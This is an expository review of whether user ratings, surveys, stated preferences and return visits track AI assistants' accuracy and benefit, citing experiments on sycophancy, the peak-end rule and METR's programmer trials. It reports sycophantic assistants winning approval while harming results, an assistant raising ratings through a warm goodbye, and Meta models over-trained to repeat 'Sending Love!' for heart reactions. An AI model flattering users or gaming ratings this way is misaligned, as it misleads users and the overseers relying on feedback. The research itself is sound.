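Better models could change who gives feedback. Sharma and colleagues found more disempowerment potential in conversations about subjects such as relationships and health than in technical ones. Suppose that 5% of personal conversations and 1% of technical ones are worrying, and that these rates never change. At first, personal conversations make up 20% of those with feedback, so the overall rate of worrying conversations is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1%, or 1.8%. Then a new model makes fewer programming mistakes, so programmers send fewer complaints, and personal conversations grow to half of those with feedback.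 The overall rate rises to 3%, although neither kind of conversation has become more worrying.

A company can check for this by calculating the trend separately for each kind of conversation. That wouldn't catch a change within one kind, such as lonelier people starting to rate their conversations about relationships. Taking a random sample of all conversations, rated or not, would avoid the problem, but outside judges would have to assess most of the sample.

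### Satisfaction surveys and the people who left

Survey companies can ask users for ratings instead of waiting for them to press a button, but they still have to decide whose ratings to count. In August 2026, the polling company YouGov published a ranking that put Claude first among AI tools in the UK. TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* reported the result as evidence that Claude "delivers more usable results".

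*Which AI tool are users most satisfied with?* (Sellers, 2026) reports net satisfaction scores for March to July 2026 from BrandIndex, YouGov's daily survey of opinions about brands. YouGov asked current and former users of each tool whether they were satisfied or dissatisfied, then subtracted the dissatisfied share from the satisfied share. Claude's net score was 56.2, followed by Gemini's 46.5 and ChatGPT's 46.0.

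YouGov also reported current and former users separately. If the overall score simply pools the two groups, it is possible to work out how many of each tool's raters were still using it:

*overall score = share of current users × their score + share of former users × their score*

| Tool | Overall | Current users | Former users | Implied share of current users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 56.2 | 74.5 | 21.8 | 65% |
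| ChatGPT | 46.0 | 66.6 | 2.9 | 68% |
| DeepSeek | 35.1 | 77.2 | 14.7 | 33% |
| Grok | 24.6 | 57.7 | −4.7 | 47% |

DeepSeek's current users were more satisfied than those of any other tool, but it came seventh overall, apparently because about two-thirds of its raters had stopped using it. If its raters had included the same proportions of current and former users as Claude's, DeepSeek would have scored 55.5, almost the same as Claude.

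That doesn't make 55.5 the fairer figure, because people often leave a tool when they are dissatisfied with it. Suppose 70 of a tool's 100 users are satisfied and 30 are dissatisfied, for a net score of 40. If 20 of the dissatisfied users leave, a survey of the remaining 80 would give a score of (70 − 10) ÷ 80, or 75, although nobody has changed their mind. But people also leave for reasons that have little to do with quality. Many may have tried DeepSeek out of curiosity when it was in the news and then gone back to the assistant they knew.

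The mix of current and former users doesn't explain Claude's lead over ChatGPT or Gemini. Claude scored higher than both among current users and highest of any tool among former users.

Differences in who tries each tool may explain part of that lead. YouGov's *UK AI brand rankings 2026* (2026) reports that 36.6% of UK AI users had heard of Claude, compared with 92.7% for ChatGPT. Claude was also more popular with office workers and professionals than with people in jobs such as driving and catering. Claude's users may have been more likely to choose it for a particular purpose, while some people use Siri only because it came with their phone. TechRadar similarly notes that the survey can't show how satisfaction depends on whether a tool is easy to come across or people have to seek it out.

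The US version of the survey also put Claude first, but by a smaller margin. In *The AI model insurers keep signing deals with*, Sellers reports scores of 59.3 for Claude and 57.7 for Apple Intelligence, from samples of more than 530 current and former users. With 530 people, a net score of this size has a standard error of roughly 3 points, so chance could easily explain the 1.6-point gap. The article on the UK survey gives no sample size for its satisfaction scores.

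Other surveys in 2026 ranked the assistants differently. The American Customer Satisfaction Index surveyed 2,711 US adults and scored satisfaction from 0 to 100. Its report, *As AI Use Grows, Americans Worry About Losing Human Interaction* (2026), puts Gemini first with 76, followed by Claude and ChatGPT with 73 each. *Beyond Benchmarks* surveyed 388 active users and found no statistically significant difference in satisfaction among Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. These surveys differed in their questions, dates and respondents, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from selection.

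ACSI's figures show how much satisfaction varies between groups. ChatGPT scored 80 among paying subscribers, seven points above its overall score. Paying customers get extra features, but people also tend to subscribe to a product they already like. Users' age matters less. Gen Z users scored AI platforms at 69 and older generations at 74, so the share of Gen Z users would have to differ by 60 percentage points between two assistants to produce a three-point gap like the one between Gemini and Claude.

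### After a reply, a session or a month

The former users in YouGov's survey rated from memory, and some may have been remembering a version of the assistant that no longer existed. Rating a reply straight away avoids this problem. *Beyond Turing* (2019) recommends thumbs buttons for both single replies and whole conversations, partly because users then don't have to rely on memory. But someone rating a single reply doesn't yet know how the session will turn out.

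| When users rate | What they can judge | What they can't yet judge, or may have forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| After one reply | Whether the reply was clear and seemed relevant | Whether the assistant will finish the task |
| After the session | Whether it seemed worth the effort | Whether the result works in practice |
| Weeks later | Whether the result held up | How individual replies seemed at the time |

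Timing also affects who responds. A user who gives up after the second reply may press thumbs-down on it but never see a question at the end of the session. A survey sent to active customers a month later would miss everyone who had left by then.

*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) found that outside judges agreed with users more closely on single replies than on whole conversations. In 33 conversations where their ratings differed by at least two points, the judges had sometimes missed what annoyed the user, such as an impolite or out-of-date answer. Adding up an outside judge's scores for each reply is therefore unlikely to reproduce the score a user would give at the end.

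Users' reactions during a conversation may not predict their final rating. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* found no correlation between Alexa Prize ratings and the praise or complaints users voiced during the conversation. *Tartan* (2018), about another Alexa Prize bot, found that ratings were higher when users' remarks were more positive. Conversations in which the user agreed with the bot at least once were rated 9% higher than those in which the user disagreed at least once. The two results may differ because explicit praise is rarer than a friendly tone.

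### The peak-end rule

The peak-end rule may explain why a final rating can differ from the average of what came before. According to the rule, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one, and give little weight to how long it lasted. In a 1993 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds in one trial, and for the same 60 seconds plus 30 more of slightly warmer water in another. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it involved more discomfort in total.

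A simple version of the rule predicts that

*remembered rating = (peak + end) ÷ 2*

Suppose two users each get four replies with the same four levels of quality, but in opposite order, and the best reply is the peak.

| Session | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Average | Peak-end prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.25 | (5 + 5) ÷ 2 = 5 |
| Gets worse | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3.25 | (5 + 2) ÷ 2 = 3.5 |

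A session with an assistant can have both a delightful moment and an infuriating one, so it isn't obvious which is the peak. If the worst reply counts as the peak instead, the predictions fall to 3.5 and 2, but the prediction for the improving session is still 1.5 points higher.

If users rate AI assistants largely by how a session ends, an assistant could raise its ratings by saving its best suggestion for last or by saying a warm goodbye. Ratings would also depend on when the company asks for them. An assistant that fails at the start and then recovers would get a bad score if the company asks after the first reply and a good one if it asks at the end of the session.

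No one seems to have tested the rule directly with a conversational system. *Tartan* comes closest, reporting evidence that users' perceptions of a conversation are "ephemeral". If Amazon's software detected that the user wanted to leave, the contest rules required the bot to stop at once. Otherwise, the bot's own goodbye script could ask whether the user wanted to stop and exchange a few pleasantries first. Comparing the two endings can't isolate the effect of the goodbye, because users who clearly asked to leave may already have been less happy than those who got the script.

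A company could run a cleaner test by adding a friendly closing message to a random half of its sessions and asking every user for a rating afterwards. It would have to count the responses in each group, because the message might also persuade more of the satisfied users to leave a rating.

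## Whether ratings follow accuracy and results

Even if every user left an honest rating, the scores could be a poor guide to whether an assistant was right or left people better off. Checking this requires measuring both what users thought of the assistant and either what it got right or what they achieved with it. The best studies take both measurements from the same session. Others measure accuracy in one task and approval in another, or have people rate answers to someone else's question.

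### Higher accuracy, lower ratings

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by changing its standing instructions. They told the "objective" version to judge claims on their merits and to keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. They told the soft-sycophantic version to look for reasons the user might be right, and the hard-sycophantic version to put agreement ahead of accuracy. The baseline version had no instructions about its manner.

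The researchers first tested the four versions without users. On ordinary knowledge questions, all four got 53% or 54% right. In a second test, each version answered a question and then faced repeated pressure to accept a wrong answer, and their results differed sharply.

Next, 200 people each used one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. They rated their own conversations on five-point scales. The table shows how much more satisfied users of the other versions were than users of the objective version, after statistical adjustment.

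| Version | Correct answers under pressure | Satisfaction, compared with the objective version |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 |

Before adjustment, satisfaction averaged 3.76 for the objective version and 4.41 for the baseline. Trust was also lower for the objective version (3.73 versus 4.26), although people often say they want AI to be truthful.

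The hard-sycophantic version was 51 percentage points less accurate than the baseline, but users' ratings of satisfaction, trust and respect did not differ significantly between the two. Users gave lower ratings to the one version that readily disagreed with them and rated the others similarly.

It is less clear that users were penalising accuracy. The policy questions had no correct answers, so nobody saw the objective version defend a fact or the other versions abandon one. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that accuracy and ratings came from different tasks, and that their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its readiness to agree. Users may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. Participants also became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% for the baseline. Losing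 confidence can be a sensible response to a good counterargument, but it may be unpleasant, which could also have lowered the ratings.

To look for a practical benefit, a second experiment had another 198 people draft two emails, get feedback from one of the versions and revise. A language model that was not told which version had given the feedback then graded the emails from 0 to 5. The average email improved by 0.30 points, and final quality did not differ significantly between versions. The estimates are consistent with differences of up to about 0.2 points, which would be large relative to that gain, and the emails may have been too easy to show the value of good criticism. The objective version resisted pressure on factual questions but was not a detectably better writing coach, so a benchmark score cannot replace measuring what users achieve.

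### Advice about a quarrel

Giving personal advice offers an assistant more opportunity to please users at the user's expense. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real past conflict from their lives with an assistant that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. They then rated the conversation.

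On seven-point scales, people who had talked to the endorsing assistant rated its responses about half a point higher in quality. They were also about one point more convinced that they had been in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They were more inclined to use the assistant again.

In the other two experiments, participants read a single reply to a dilemma they only imagined being in. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person in each one to be in the wrong. Across all three experiments, participants who got flattering replies rated them about 9% to 15% higher for quality and were 10% to 28% less willing to repair the conflict.

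In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues showed readers the same text but told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. Readers rated its quality 0.64 points higher when told it came from a person, but the label had no detectable effect on their sense of being right or their willingness to make amends. Readers who give a reply a low rating may therefore still be influenced by its advice.

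It is harder to establish whether the flattered participants were worse off. Willingness to apologise was also self-reported, and nobody checked who actually apologised. The closest evidence of behaviour comes from the letters participants wrote to the other person. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of letters after a critical reply and 50% after a flattering one. In the live conversations, the researchers heard only one side of each quarrel, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined dilemmas avoid this problem, but the raters had no personal stake in them.

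The experiments also had no neutral assistant, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. The difference in ratings could therefore come from users rewarding flattery, penalizing criticism or both. Naveed and Fain's results suggest that the penalty matters more, since extra flattery did not raise ratings above the baseline.

### Poor results that users blame on themselves

Success is easier to measure in programming than in a quarrel. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to fix two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per program, and worked on one with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and the other with a chatbot that tended to correct them.

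The researchers scored each repair on a scale where 0% meant no improvement and 100% matched a program with all four errors fixed. Students averaged 49% with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. Yet they did not rate the two significantly differently for helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment. In interviews, 17 of the 24 described no difference related to sycophancy.

Some students noticed that one session had gone worse but blamed themselves. One thought they had asked the sycophantic chatbot irrelevant or uninformed questions. Another student wrongly insisted to the corrective chatbot that a program was not overfitting (learning its training examples too closely to cope with new ones). The student ignored the chatbot's correction and later gave it a low reliability rating because of that correction.

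A sample of 24 can miss modest differences in ratings, so one chatbot may have been more popular than the other. The students were also told to write down their theories about the errors before chatting, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more to agree with than it might get in ordinary use. Neither limitation explains away the main result, that students' opinions of the two chatbots differed little despite a large difference in what they achieved.

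Effective help can even lower a rating if it takes effort from the user. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) describes an experiment with prompts that made people analyse their task and make decisions while working with AI. These people performed better than other participants but rated the AI as less helpful. The researchers compare them to students in active classes, who learn more than students in conventional lectures but feel they have learned less. Users notice the effort immediately but can't see how much worse their work would have been without it.

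### Answers that experts would correct

Prakash and colleagues surveyed abuse survivors, who had no outcome to observe because they were rating answers to other people's questions. Two researchers separately checked answers against authoritative sources for accuracy, completeness and safety.

Survivors' ratings did not differ significantly between the 22 answers that passed on all three counts and the rest. This is only weak evidence that users can't recognise good advice. The researchers split the answers by assistant as well as by quality, and Aimee, one of the two specialised chatbots, had only two perfect answers. With three or four people rating each answer, those two received about seven ratings in total. Survivors also rated whether they could follow the advice, not whether it was correct, so the two sets of judges answered different questions.

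The averages for whole assistants are more informative. Readers had the most confidence in Aimee, although the experts judged 74% of its answers unsafe, the highest share of the four assistants. Many unsafe answers didn't include a needed warning, such as that changing a password or removing spyware might provoke the abuser. Readers can easily miss an omission, though these readers had relevant experience and often mentioned fear of retaliation in their comments.

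Survivors had the least confidence in Ruth, the other specialised chatbot, which also had the largest share of answers with inaccuracies, at 62%. But they may have marked Ruth down for its length and agreed with the experts by coincidence. Ruth opened every answer with a standard preamble, and it received 41 of the 71 complaints that an answer was overwhelming.

### Approval before regret

Sharma and colleagues analyzed more than 500,000 interactions with Claude that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They found that interactions with a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs, judgments or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

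The researchers also looked for signs in the conversation that the harm had already happened. Some users had sent a message written by Claude and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". When users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its judgments in this way, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average, but when they had adopted a false belief, it was still above average. People can regret a message once they see how it was received, but someone who still holds a false belief has no reason to withdraw their approval.

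The method itself accounts for part of the fall in approval. Regret and a thumbs-down both express the user's opinion, so they are likely to occur together. The researchers could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and mentioned it.

The higher ratings also don't show that users liked the risky part. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to a whole conversation, and there was no record of how the same people would have rated a less risky response. They might have rated it just as highly. Topic doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across topics.

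The bias in thumbs feedback does not necessarily carry over into a trained model. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores responses for use in training, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference. This did not much change the share of such responses, so the model did not show users' apparent preference for them, but it did little to reduce them either.

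### Feeling faster

People can misjudge how AI affects the time they spend on a task, even though time is one of the easiest results to measure. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Afterwards they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer when AI was allowed.

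These programmers were timed, and they were judging their own work in a field they knew. But each did a given task only once, so they had to guess how long it would have taken the other way. A user who calls an assistant helpful is often making the same kind of guess.

The size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and the result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) reported on a second trial of more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time, and 47 new ones took an estimated 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than these estimates.

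The reason is that programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they were not submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose this programmer has one such task and another that takes 10 hours with AI and 9 without. AI would cut the total from 29 hours to 12, but if the programmer submits only the second task, the trial would record an 11% slowdown. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people unwilling to take part.

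An outcome measure can have the same problem as optional ratings, because people choose what enters the data. So the second trial is poor evidence on whether programmers still overestimate the benefit. Their enthusiasm may now be largely justified, though METR still considers reports of very high gains unreliable. In its later survey, technical workers put their speed at three times normal, but the survey had no timings to check their estimates against.

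### When ratings do follow results

Whether ratings follow accuracy depends largely on how many errors users notice. Suppose that assistant A makes 10 errors in 100 answers and assistant B makes 30. Users give a thumbs-up unless they notice an error, but A loses another 5 thumbs-up per 100 answers because it is blunt. If users notice the same share of each assistant's errors, A gets more thumbs-up than B only when that share is above a quarter.

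| Thumbs-up per 100 answers | Users notice 90% of errors | Users notice 10% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| A (accurate but blunt) | 100 − 9 − 5 = 86 | 100 − 1 − 5 = 94 |
| B (less accurate but warm) | 100 − 27 = 73 | 100 − 3 = 97 |

A's lead is

*share of errors noticed × difference in errors − cost of bluntness*

A makes 20 fewer errors than the other assistant but loses 5 points for being less warm, so it gets the higher approval rate only if users notice more than a quarter of the errors. If the two assistants were equally warm, A would always lead, but by only 2 points when users notice a tenth of the errors. Both assistants also score better when users notice fewer errors, so a high approval rate is particularly weak evidence of accuracy in subjects users can't check.

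Ratings follow results more closely when users can see those results. In Bo and colleagues' study, students could see performance figures for the program they were repairing, and on one of eight items they agreed more strongly that the program had improved with the corrective chatbot. The finding is tentative, given the number of items and a p-value of 0.04, but it makes sense that students judged the program more accurately than the chatbot. In Ferreira and colleagues' recipe and repair sessions, users also knew how far they had got, and those who finished a task gave ratings over a star higher than those who never started one.

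*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) compares three ways for an assistant to offer help unprompted. Participants got 62% of answers right when the help adapted properly to them, 55% when it adapted at random and 51% when it adapted wrongly. They also rated their own performance significantly higher with the well-adapted help than with either alternative. People can therefore detect a difference of 7 to 11 percentage points in accuracy, at least when they rate their own performance.

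The largest encouraging result comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), in which 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions, such as estimating a tax bill or dividing money between savings and shares. Before each final decision, participants talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to a more sycophantic one, or had no chatbot. They rated their conversations without knowing which chatbot they had.

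On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chatbot. The more sycophantic one reduced them by less, though the difference between the two chatbots was not significant in every analysis. Participants also rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable, so their ratings put the two in the same order as the results did. However, they were more certain of their decisions after talking to the more sycophantic chatbot, so an evaluator who asked "How sure are you of your answer?" would have preferred the one that helped less.

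This result is compatible with Naveed and Fain's, since users in neither study preferred an assistant that was more sycophantic than an ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing assistants may already be about as agreeable as users want. Their experiment did not include a chatbot that was less agreeable than usual, the case in which Naveed and Fain found that ratings and accuracy diverged. Ratings might therefore reveal when an assistant flatters too much, but users might still mark down one that corrects them more often than they are used to.

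Ratings given soon after each interaction can be more sensitive to differences between assistants than an overall rating at the end. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) compares two assistants that gave alerts during a time-critical task with 20 scenes. When participants rated the scenes individually, they found one assistant helpful in 92.9% of them and the other in 83.8%, and the gap widened as the session went on. On a questionnaire at the end, their answers differed on only one item, whether the assistant had told them what they needed to know. More sensitive ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, though, since users could be just as quick to notice a change in tone.

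Knowledge of the subject should also help, because it lets users spot errors that are not otherwise visible. One student in Bo and colleagues' study said that wrong information was easy to recognise in a familiar field but not in this task. The study's data give this idea only limited support, because neither familiarity with the subject nor frequent use of chatbots predicted which students noticed the sycophancy. However, all the students were near-beginners, which left little room for a difference to appear. The programmers in METR's first trial were experts and could presumably recognise faulty code, but their expertise did not enable them to judge how long the work would have taken without AI.

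Asking users to rate the result instead of the assistant gives a somewhat better measure, but the two ratings are hard to separate. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.60 between users' ratings of an outcome and their ratings of the AI agent that helped produce it, across 191 pairs of ratings. Good agents may produce good work, or users who like an agent may rate its work generously. The ratings alone can't be used to tell which explanation is right, so the researchers also scored the work independently against written criteria.

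## Whether what users say, rate and choose agree

Users can misjudge what an assistant did for them, and what they say, how they rate and what they choose can also seem to conflict. Someone may say they want an assistant that corrects them, give four stars to one that does, and spend the next month using one that doesn't. A company would get a different idea of what this person wants depending on whether it looked at a survey, a rating form or a usage log.

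A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, and a revealed preference is what their choices suggest they want. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) credits the idea of revealed preference to Samuelson in 1938. A self-report rating shares features with both, because the user gives an opinion, as in a survey, but about a session they have just had.

Stated preferences and ratings can differ because survey questions are usually abstract, while users rate specific sessions. A user may say in a survey that accuracy matters, then rate a session partly on the length, tone and layout of the answers. Ratings and choices can differ because a choice has larger consequences for the user than a rating does. Stated preferences and choices can differ because people's wishes change over time. A user who resolves on Sunday to stop chatting late at night may still open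 the app at midnight on Monday.

### What people say they want

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries wrote when asked to imagine telling an AI how to behave. Truthfulness was the most common value, appearing in 49% of answers, followed by friendliness and care (23%), then usefulness and politeness (22% each).

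These answers were quick, averaging about 40 words, and respondents did not have to say what they would give up for truthfulness. People also tend not to mention what they take for granted, so although only about 2% asked for privacy, the others may still want it. The percentages are approximate because two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49), but truthfulness led by a wide margin.

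Respondents also meant different things by truth. Most used words such as "factual" or "accurate", but some wanted expert consensus, some wanted all sides of a question, and some wanted unpopular opinions they thought others were suppressing. An assistant that quotes a health agency would satisfy some respondents and annoy others. The respondents came from PRISM, a public dataset whose participants later chatted with several models. One participant asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda.

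Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations. Of the 12 responses that made factual claims, nine contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the response with the most mistakes. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author, so these two users may have valued truth and still chosen the wrong answer.

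### Whether stated wishes predict ratings

A better test compares each person's stated wishes with their own ratings of responses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) did this for 1,396 PRISM participants. Before chatting, the participants rated the importance of seven qualities from 0 to 100. Up to four models then answered each opening message, and the participants scored each response from 1 to 100, giving 29,347 ratings.

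Most people said most qualities mattered. Helpfulness averaged 90, factuality 89 and good writing 87, so the researchers looked at which qualities each person put above the others. They then measured those qualities in the text, for example by counting numbers and capitalised words to measure factuality.

On these measures, people's stated priorities hardly predicted what they rewarded. If someone ranked a quality one standard deviation higher, a response with one standard deviation more of it gained only 0.09 extra points, which was indistinguishable from zero. This is not strong evidence that people don't know what they want, because the text measures were poor. Participants found longer responses more factual, but did not noticeably do so for responses with more numbers and names.

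When Chen and colleagues instead measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the response, the gain was 0.93 points. The average gain disappeared when they mismatched the qualities, for instance by pairing a wish for creativity with a model's reputation for safety. People who said they cared about a quality therefore tended to favour models that others found strong in it. Part of the apparent conflict between what people say and how they rate comes from how researchers turn a word such as "factual" into a measurement.

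Length had the strongest link with ratings of any feature the researchers measured, although the survey had not asked about it. A response one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. Participants' written feedback did reflect their preferences about length, though, as those who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in later conversations. The typical response in this dataset from late 2023 was only 57 words long, so the general preference for longer responses may not apply to today's assistants.

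Even when users describe their preferences accurately, their statements may help little in predicting a particular choice. A statistical model given no information about the individual correctly predicted which of two responses a participant would rate higher 65.8% of the time. Adding the participant's stated priorities did not detectably improve accuracy. Adding their written feedback from other conversations raised it by 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model, still without personal information, raised it by 1.11 points. Participants typically had only six conversations each, so a longer history might reveal more about them.

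People can also find it hard to put their preferences into words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people conveyed their preferences to an AI more effectively through choices than through written instructions. They often did not recognise which method worked better for them, and many let the less accurate version of the AI decide for them.

### Choosing between three assistants

The clearest recent experiment on choice comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They asked 500 Americans to describe a personal situation on which they wanted advice. Each person then discussed it with three unlabelled assistants in random order, sending three messages to each. One assistant affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Participants then said which they would most want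 to keep talking to.

People chose the sycophantic assistant 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their assistant had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging assistant more often said that theirs had given objective advice.

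This choice seems to conflict with what people say they want from AI. In another of the studies, 228 people rated how important different kinds of support would be when they discussed a problem. Those asked about an AI rated emotional support 0.77 standard deviations lower than those asked about a friend, partner or relative, while both groups valued practical advice about equally. Yet many people choosing an AI for advice chose the one that made them feel understood. They may not have expected to want this from an AI until they experienced it.

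The experiment is weaker evidence that people prefer sycophantic assistants to the ones they already use. Because ordinary models tend to flatter, Ibrahim and colleagues ran the neutral assistant's replies through the language model a second time to remove validating language. Participants therefore couldn't choose an assistant as agreeable as an ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann included an ordinary chatbot, and their participants rated it above a more sycophantic one. Participants in the choice experiment also gave up nothing by choosing, so their answers were closer to ratings than to decisions about which product to use or pay for.

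Ibrahim and colleagues followed a separate group for three weeks, in which each person who had an assistant held 12 conversations with it. Users of the sycophantic assistant consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than users of the neutral one did. But in a shorter study with 391 people, the sycophantic assistant scored higher for emotional support and validation and not detectably higher for practical advice. High helpfulness ratings may therefore partly reflect how supported users felt.

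The three-week study also found a downside that ratings of the assistant would not capture. Users of the sycophantic assistant were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. They did not spend detectably less time with other people.

### Liking an assistant and wanting more of it

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but a person can keep reaching for a phone they no longer enjoy using. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether this happens with AI.

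Researchers altered the internal activity of an open language model to make five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Of the 2,028 British adults who signed up, 1,996 went on to talk to a randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half of the participants discussed personal matters and half discussed UK policy. After each conversation, participants rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the assistant was from 0 to 100.

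At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had fallen to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging. A company that tested only first conversations would have overestimated the lasting advantage nearly threefold. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two types at any stage, so a company relying on them would not have made this mistake.

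Wanting moved differently. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. This sadness grew over the month, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Users of those versions also ended the study nearly 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, after adjustment for how inclined they had been at the start. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by how their liking and their sadness at parting had changed:

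| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

For most people, liking and wanting moved together. But 23% wanted the assistant more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependence. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person fell into this group. The study sorted everyone into four groups by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell, so some of the 23% may have changed very little. Sadness at an ending is also an indirect measure of wanting, and much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. After the month, the relationship-seeking versions had produced no detectable benefit to users' emotional or social health.

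The researchers paid participants to come back, so they couldn't use attendance as a measure of wanting. Instead, they let people spend extra time saying goodbye to the assistant at the end, and 44% did. Those who said goodbye reported much more sadness at parting than those who didn't. On average, the share who said goodbye did not differ significantly between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions, although people liked the relationship-seeking versions more. Saying goodbye also seems to have meant different things to different people. After saying goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse, compared with no more than 3.5% for any other version.

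### Ratings and return visits

Field data can show whether people who rate an assistant highly are more likely to return. The most direct evidence comes from *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta's study of its assistant, Meta AI. The researchers compared users' feedback on their first day with whether they were active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for factors such as how many prompts they had sent.

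The study reports odds ratios, not a correlation. The last column of the table below converts them into return rates for a hypothetical group in which 40% of users would otherwise come back.

| First-day feedback, 10 percentage points higher | Change in odds of returning | Return rate, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions | +8% | 41.9% |
| Thumbs-up | +5% | 41.2% |
| Thumbs-down | −7% | 38.3% |

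Ratings and return visits therefore moved in the same direction, but ratings only weakly predict whether a particular user will return. If the same odds ratio held from no thumbs-up to 100%, the odds of returning would rise by a factor of 1.05¹⁰, or 1.63, and the return rate would go from 40% to 52%. This modest link may not mean that better answers bring people back, because enthusiastic people may press hearts and return however good the answers are.

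Training an assistant to get a certain reaction more often can also change what that reaction means. When Meta trained models to attract heart reactions, one version received 28% more of them in a live test. Too much of this training led models to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which may please users without giving them a reason to return.

Other evidence also suggests a weak link. *Reading Between the Lines* estimated programmers' feelings from the wording of their prompts, not from ratings, and found a correlation of 0.15 with whether they used the tool again, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. In the Alexa Prize, returning users gave the bot *Audrey* (2020) a higher median rating than new users did. This could be because the bot used what it had learned about them, or because people who disliked it were less likely to return.

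An assistant can get high satisfaction ratings even if most of its users don't return. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes an assistant for policy and development research. Of 100 people who answered a pop-up survey, 72% said they were satisfied and would recommend it to a colleague, but 73.4% of all users had only one session. The people who answered the survey may have been more enthusiastic than other users. Some users may also have had a single question, found the answer and had no reason to return.

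Paying for an assistant would be a stronger sign that users value it than returning to it, because paying costs them money. But there is little evidence linking payment to ratings, beyond the finding that paying ChatGPT subscribers are more satisfied.

### When use is not a sign of liking

People give something up when they act, which is a good reason to take behaviour seriously, but it still needs interpreting. *Recognising the importance of preference change* cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation alone can't establish both what a person wants and how rationally they pursue it. For instance, a user whose logs show chats until two every morning may value the conversation more than sleep, or may be unable to stop.

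Switching costs create a similar problem even for a perfectly rational user. Such a user stays with assistant A as long as

*value of A ≥ value of B − cost of switching*

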